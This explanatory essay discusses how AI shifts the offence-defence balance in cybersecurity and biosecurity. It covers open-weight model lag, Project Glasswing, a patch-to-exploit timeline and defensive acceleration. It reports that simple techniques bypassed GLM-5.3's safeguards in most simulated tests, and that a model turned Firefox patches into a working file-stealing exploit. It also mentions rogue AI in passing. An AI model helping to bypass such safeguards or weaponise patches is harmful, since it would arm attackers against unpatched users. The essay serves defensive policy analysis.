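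Big developers can widen this gap by spending more and keeping their best algorithms secret. But if any of them releases an open-weight model, the gang can download it without paying to train it. The gang's wait therefore depends mostly on when someone richer releases a model.

### When being ahead doesn't help

A stronger AI may not be enough for defenders if the attack is much easier than the defence. Pilz and colleagues note that even a very capable AI for predicting protein structures may not easily find a cure for a poison that a somewhat weaker AI helped to design.

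The defenders' lead can also disappear, because AI can get so good at a task that further improvement hardly matters. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with over 99 percent accuracy since the early 2000s. Once both sides' AIs reach that point, the result depends on the kind of attack. If both sides can find every flaw in a program, the defenders win, as in Garfinkel and Dafoe's software model. But attackers probably win when both sides can design a pathogen and its vaccine, because the vaccine still has to reach people.

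Defenders with better AI than criminals may not have better AI than a hostile state, which can afford to train models close to the best. A developer with the best AI may also have no right to enter a hospital's network and no commercial reason to protect it. Pilz and colleagues suggest that governments may have to pay for such protection, and that they should prepare ways to restrict capabilities that heavily favour attackers before those capabilities spread.

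### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher, argues in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* against trying to keep dangerous capabilities from terrorists indefinitely. She distinguishes policies aimed at the most advanced AI from policies aimed at a fixed level of capability. Governments can watch the few enormous computing clusters that train the most advanced models. But a terrorist needs only enough capability for one kind of attack, and that level of capability gets cheaper every year. She compares this to a world in which a nuclear weapon needed less and less uranium. Governments would eventually have to watch everyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium.

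Toner would instead treat the time before a capability spreads as an "adaptation buffer", when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Much of the preparation doesn't need AI. Her examples include teaching critical infrastructure operators about the coming attacks, screening DNA orders and stockpiling protective equipment. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues had also argued that controlling which systems exist and how they spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows.

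The buffer can be longer than the access lag, the time from when the first developers or defenders have a capability to when anyone can get it. Suppose tests predict a capability three months before any model has it, and an open-weight model has it six months after the first model does. Defenders then have nine months. Toner wants to lengthen the buffer with better forecasts and limited delays to open releases.

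She doesn't promise this will be enough. Someone might discover a technique that suddenly makes already downloaded models much better at hacking, which would leave defenders with no buffer. She also limits her argument to misuse by people. Societies have long experience of adapting to the misuse of dangerous tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than they are.

### How long the lag is now

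Open-weight models are about half a year behind closed models in cyber capabilities. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* compares models on an index from the research group Epoch AI. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* dates this estimate to 16 October 2026. The lag may be shrinking, since AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put it at four to seven months for slightly older models, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025.

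The lag across all abilities is shorter. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) found that on 3 December the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, matched a score a closed model had reached 93 days earlier.

However, attackers could download an equally good model only 64 days after the closed model reached that score, because Kimi's developer released the weights on 4 November. The 93-day figure also counts the 29 days since that release and will keep growing until someone releases a better open-weight model, so 64 days is more useful for planning a defence. Raschka compares only publicly available models, though, so defenders with access to private ones may have had longer.

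### Glasswing, Daybreak and Cyber Shield

Anthropic tried to use this lag with Project Glasswing. In early April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview to about 50 organisations to search important software for flaws before attackers had a similar model. By 22 May, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic and these organisations had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities. HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue* reports that Cloudflare, which runs a large part of the internet's infrastructure, found about 2,000 bugs in its own critical systems, 400 of them serious. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced in June that about 150 more organisations would join.

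By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, and Anthropic was giving additional vetted security teams access to models with reduced safeguards, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026).

Maintainers have fixed flaws much more slowly than Anthropic has reported them. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings that Anthropic had reported by November, of which only 217 were marked as fixed. Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and recorded just 15 more fixes. Some reports also wasted maintainers' time. The maintainers of curl, a widely used data transfer tool, rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

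VulnCheck's count of 217 apparently leaves out the flaws that Glasswing's partners fixed in their own software, since Mozilla alone fixed 271. The project has therefore repaired more than the count suggests, but it is hard to say how much more. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic said in May that the limit on progress was now verifying, disclosing and patching flaws rather than finding them.

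OpenAI has a similar programme called Daybreak. Both companies require organisations to register before using the models that are best at exploiting flaws, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. In *a year to fix security*, a post on a personal blog, the programmer jyn credits the two programmes with helping companies, foundations, governments and charities fix flaws, but notes that both became paid products after their initial funding, which could leave out the organisations that most need help.

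Z.ai gave defenders a much shorter head start. When it announced GLM-5.3 in August, it withheld the weights for two weeks while selected security partners used the model (Axios, *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking*, 2026). After that, anyone could download it. In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) found that simple techniques got past its safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of Anthropic's simulated tests. Like Mythos Preview, GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own. Glasswing's first partners therefore had less than five months before attackers could get a model of the same kind.

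In June, Tom Uren argued on Lawfare that progress in open-weight models made the debate about restricting Mythos moot. He was right that the restriction couldn't last, but Mozilla had already used the head start to repair Firefox.

Britain's planned Cyber Shield would have the government's own AI agents carry out the defence, which goes further than giving defenders a tool. This could help organisations that lack the staff to use a model like Mythos. Martin reports that the NCSC will publish a research agenda on making such autonomous defence safe enough to use.

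### A six-month head start, day by day

Suppose defenders get a stronger AI six months before attackers can download an equally good one. They take 30 days to find a flaw and another 60 to write and test a patch. Users then install it at the rate Lohn and Jackson estimated, with half of the unpatched systems getting it every 100 days.

| Day | Event | Systems still exposed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Defenders get the stronger AI | 100% |
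| 30 | They find the flaw | 100% |
| 90 | They publish the patch | 100% |
| 92 | Attackers use the patch to build an attack | 99% |
| 180 | Attackers get an equally good AI | 54% |
| 365 | A year has passed | 15% |

If attackers had to find the flaw themselves, the six-month lead would protect nearly half of the systems in time. A lead of only 64 days would protect none, because attackers could find the flaw 26 days before the patch came out.

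But a published patch shows attackers where the flaw is, so they don't have to wait for day 180. The two days in the table come from an experiment in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026), which gave GLM-5.3 the security fixes that Mozilla had published in Firefox's code but not yet sent to users. The model had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and its fastest took 12. It built a webpage that could steal a file from any visitor, and this worked against all six versions of Firefox released between 17 September and 26 October. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, although the whole Firefox project, including preparations, cost over $100,000.

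The same approach failed against Google's Chrome browser, on which the team also spent around $100,000. The attacks on the most recent versions of Firefox needed a second, unpublished flaw, which Mozilla has since fixed. So a patch alone doesn't always give attackers everything they need. But keeping a program's source code secret doesn't reliably protect it. Anthropic reports that Mythos Preview studied 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code isn't public, and built eight attacks that took full control of the system.

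Publishing the patch is still better than leaving the flaw in place, which would expose every system from day 180. Systems that install the patch quickly are permanently safe from this flaw, but slow ones are exposed almost three months earlier than if it had not been published.

Developers can narrow this window by keeping a fix private until they can send it to users. Mozilla also normally keeps detailed bug reports private for several months after a fix, to protect people who are slow to update, according to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026). Firefox and Chrome now ship updates every week. If automatic updates reached half of the remaining machines every day, only a quarter would still be exposed two days after the patch, on day 92, and under 1 percent after a week.

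Some deadlines for secrecy are also getting shorter. Zorz (2026), in *Google Project Zero will disclose bugs after 90 days, fixed or not*, reports that the Google team that looks for security flaws will cut its limit from 90 days to 30 in 2028. If the team reported the flaw in the example on day 30, it would now publish the details on day 120, a month after the patch. Under the 2028 limit, it would publish them on day 60, a month before the patch, unless the developer worked faster.

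### Organisations that are slow to adopt defences

Many organisations would still be exposed long after day 92. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* cites a British government survey in which only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks. In the same survey, 40 percent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19 percent had trained any staff in security in the past year.

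Such organisations have often escaped attack because skilled attackers were scarce and had better targets. An organisation that goes a year without a serious breach has little reason to spend more on security the next year. A company also doesn't bear all the harm from a breach, since its customers suffer when criminals steal their data. With AI, attacking these organisations becomes worth an attacker's time.

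The 2017 WannaCry attack, which spread by itself between computers and encrypted their files, shows how much harm slow installation of patches can do. Microsoft had released a patch two months earlier, but the attack still hit hundreds of thousands of machines and caused more than $4 billion in losses.

The credit agency Equifax had a different problem in the same year. It received a warning about a software flaw in March and patched most of its systems within days, but missed one old web application. Attackers got in through it in May and took records on about 148 million Americans. Equifax didn't notice until the end of July. An audit years earlier had recommended automatic patching and a full list of the company's machines, but Equifax hadn't acted on it.

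A stronger AI might have found the forgotten application, but only if Equifax had let it search and then acted on the result. An extra month of access lag does little for an organisation that would take five months to install a patch. Such organisations may benefit less from early access to the best model than from automatic updates, or from a supplier or government service that maintains their software.

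### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin proposes defensive acceleration, which means speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, in software and well beyond it. He offers it as an alternative both to speeding up all technology and to putting dangerous technology under central control.

The blog The Course Correct, which criticises the policy, also makes a good case for it. Developers usually make a technology safe by releasing early versions and learning from what goes wrong, but they can't safely do that with a pathogen or a misaligned superintelligence. It is also hard to predict which dangers will arise. Defences already in place would help with both problems. For example, regulating every machine that makes DNA may be difficult, but a pandemic would be much harder to start if everyone could easily get vaccines and treatments.

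It can be hard to decide which technologies are defensive. One test is whether a technology lowers the cost multiple. An air filter lowers it for airborne diseases and is almost useless as a weapon. An AI that finds software flaws lowers the multiple for a browser that updates itself, but raises it for an old hospital scanner that nobody can update. A missile shield lowers the multiple for missile attacks, but can encourage its owner to strike first, as in Hendrycks's example.

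The Course Correct uses the term "naive defensive acceleration" for the belief that innovation alone can make the world favour defence. According to the paper, the policy would probably do some good, but is unlikely to deter many attackers or restrain great powers. The paper recommends more effort on alliances and on institutions that investigate and stop threats.

### The compound balance, walls and pathogens

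Two rivals who might each attack the other have two offence-defence balances, one for each direction of attack. The Course Correct multiplies them to get a compound balance, citing Glaser and Kaufmann. In its example, an imaginary Countryland must spend three times as much to seize half of Nationplace as Nationplace spends on defence, a cost multiple of 1/3. Nationplace can seize half of Countryland for only a sixth of what Countryland spends on defence, a multiple of 6. (The blog writes its ratios the other way up.) The compound balance is

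1/3 × 6 = 2

The 2 means that defence costs each country twice as much as attack. Suppose each expects the other to spend $1 billion, whether on attack or defence. Countryland would then need $3 billion to attack successfully and $6 billion to defend itself, while Nationplace would need about $170 million and $330 million. Countryland is tempted to strike first, even though attacking Nationplace is expensive, because defending itself would cost more.

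Countryland then fortifies its borders with both neighbours. This reduces the multiple for an attack by Nationplace from 6 to 1 and the compound balance from 2 to 1/3, so both countries now do better by defending. But the other neighbour, Stateground, has a secret stock of highly contagious pathogens. It had never used them because the disease would have spread back to its own people. The fortifications now keep infected people inside Countryland, so Stateground can attack with much less fear.

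The blog supposes that the compound balance between Countryland and Stateground is now 50. It combines the two conflicts by taking the geometric mean, the square root of their product:

√(1/3 × 50) ≈ 4

A result above 1 favours attack. Countryland's walls worked exactly as intended against Nationplace and left it in more danger overall.

The average is the weakest part of this argument. A country with one conflict at 50 and another at 1/50 would have a geometric mean of 1, but the second conflict wouldn't make the first any less dangerous. The blog leaves open how to combine conflicts, but suggests weighting them by expected harm or looking for any single conflict that strongly favours attack, since a rogue AI might exploit it. Looking for the worst conflict makes more sense when one attack could be catastrophic.

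The example also depends on the walls stopping almost everyone. The blog accepts that the danger may not arise if enough people still cross the border, and that Countryland might do better to ally with Stateground.

The compound balance matters for rival states, but much less for criminals and terrorists, who are people's main worry about open-weight models, because their victims won't attack them. The blog also says it makes sense to treat society as always the defender against a lone bioterrorist.

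Defences are most likely to backfire when they protect an attacker from the consequences of its own attack but not the victims. The walls did this for Stateground. An army that kept a vaccine for its own soldiers could also use the disease as a weapon more safely, though it would have little reason to use it if everyone had the vaccine. Clean air in every building would protect a terrorist's family, but it would also protect the people the terrorist wanted to infect.
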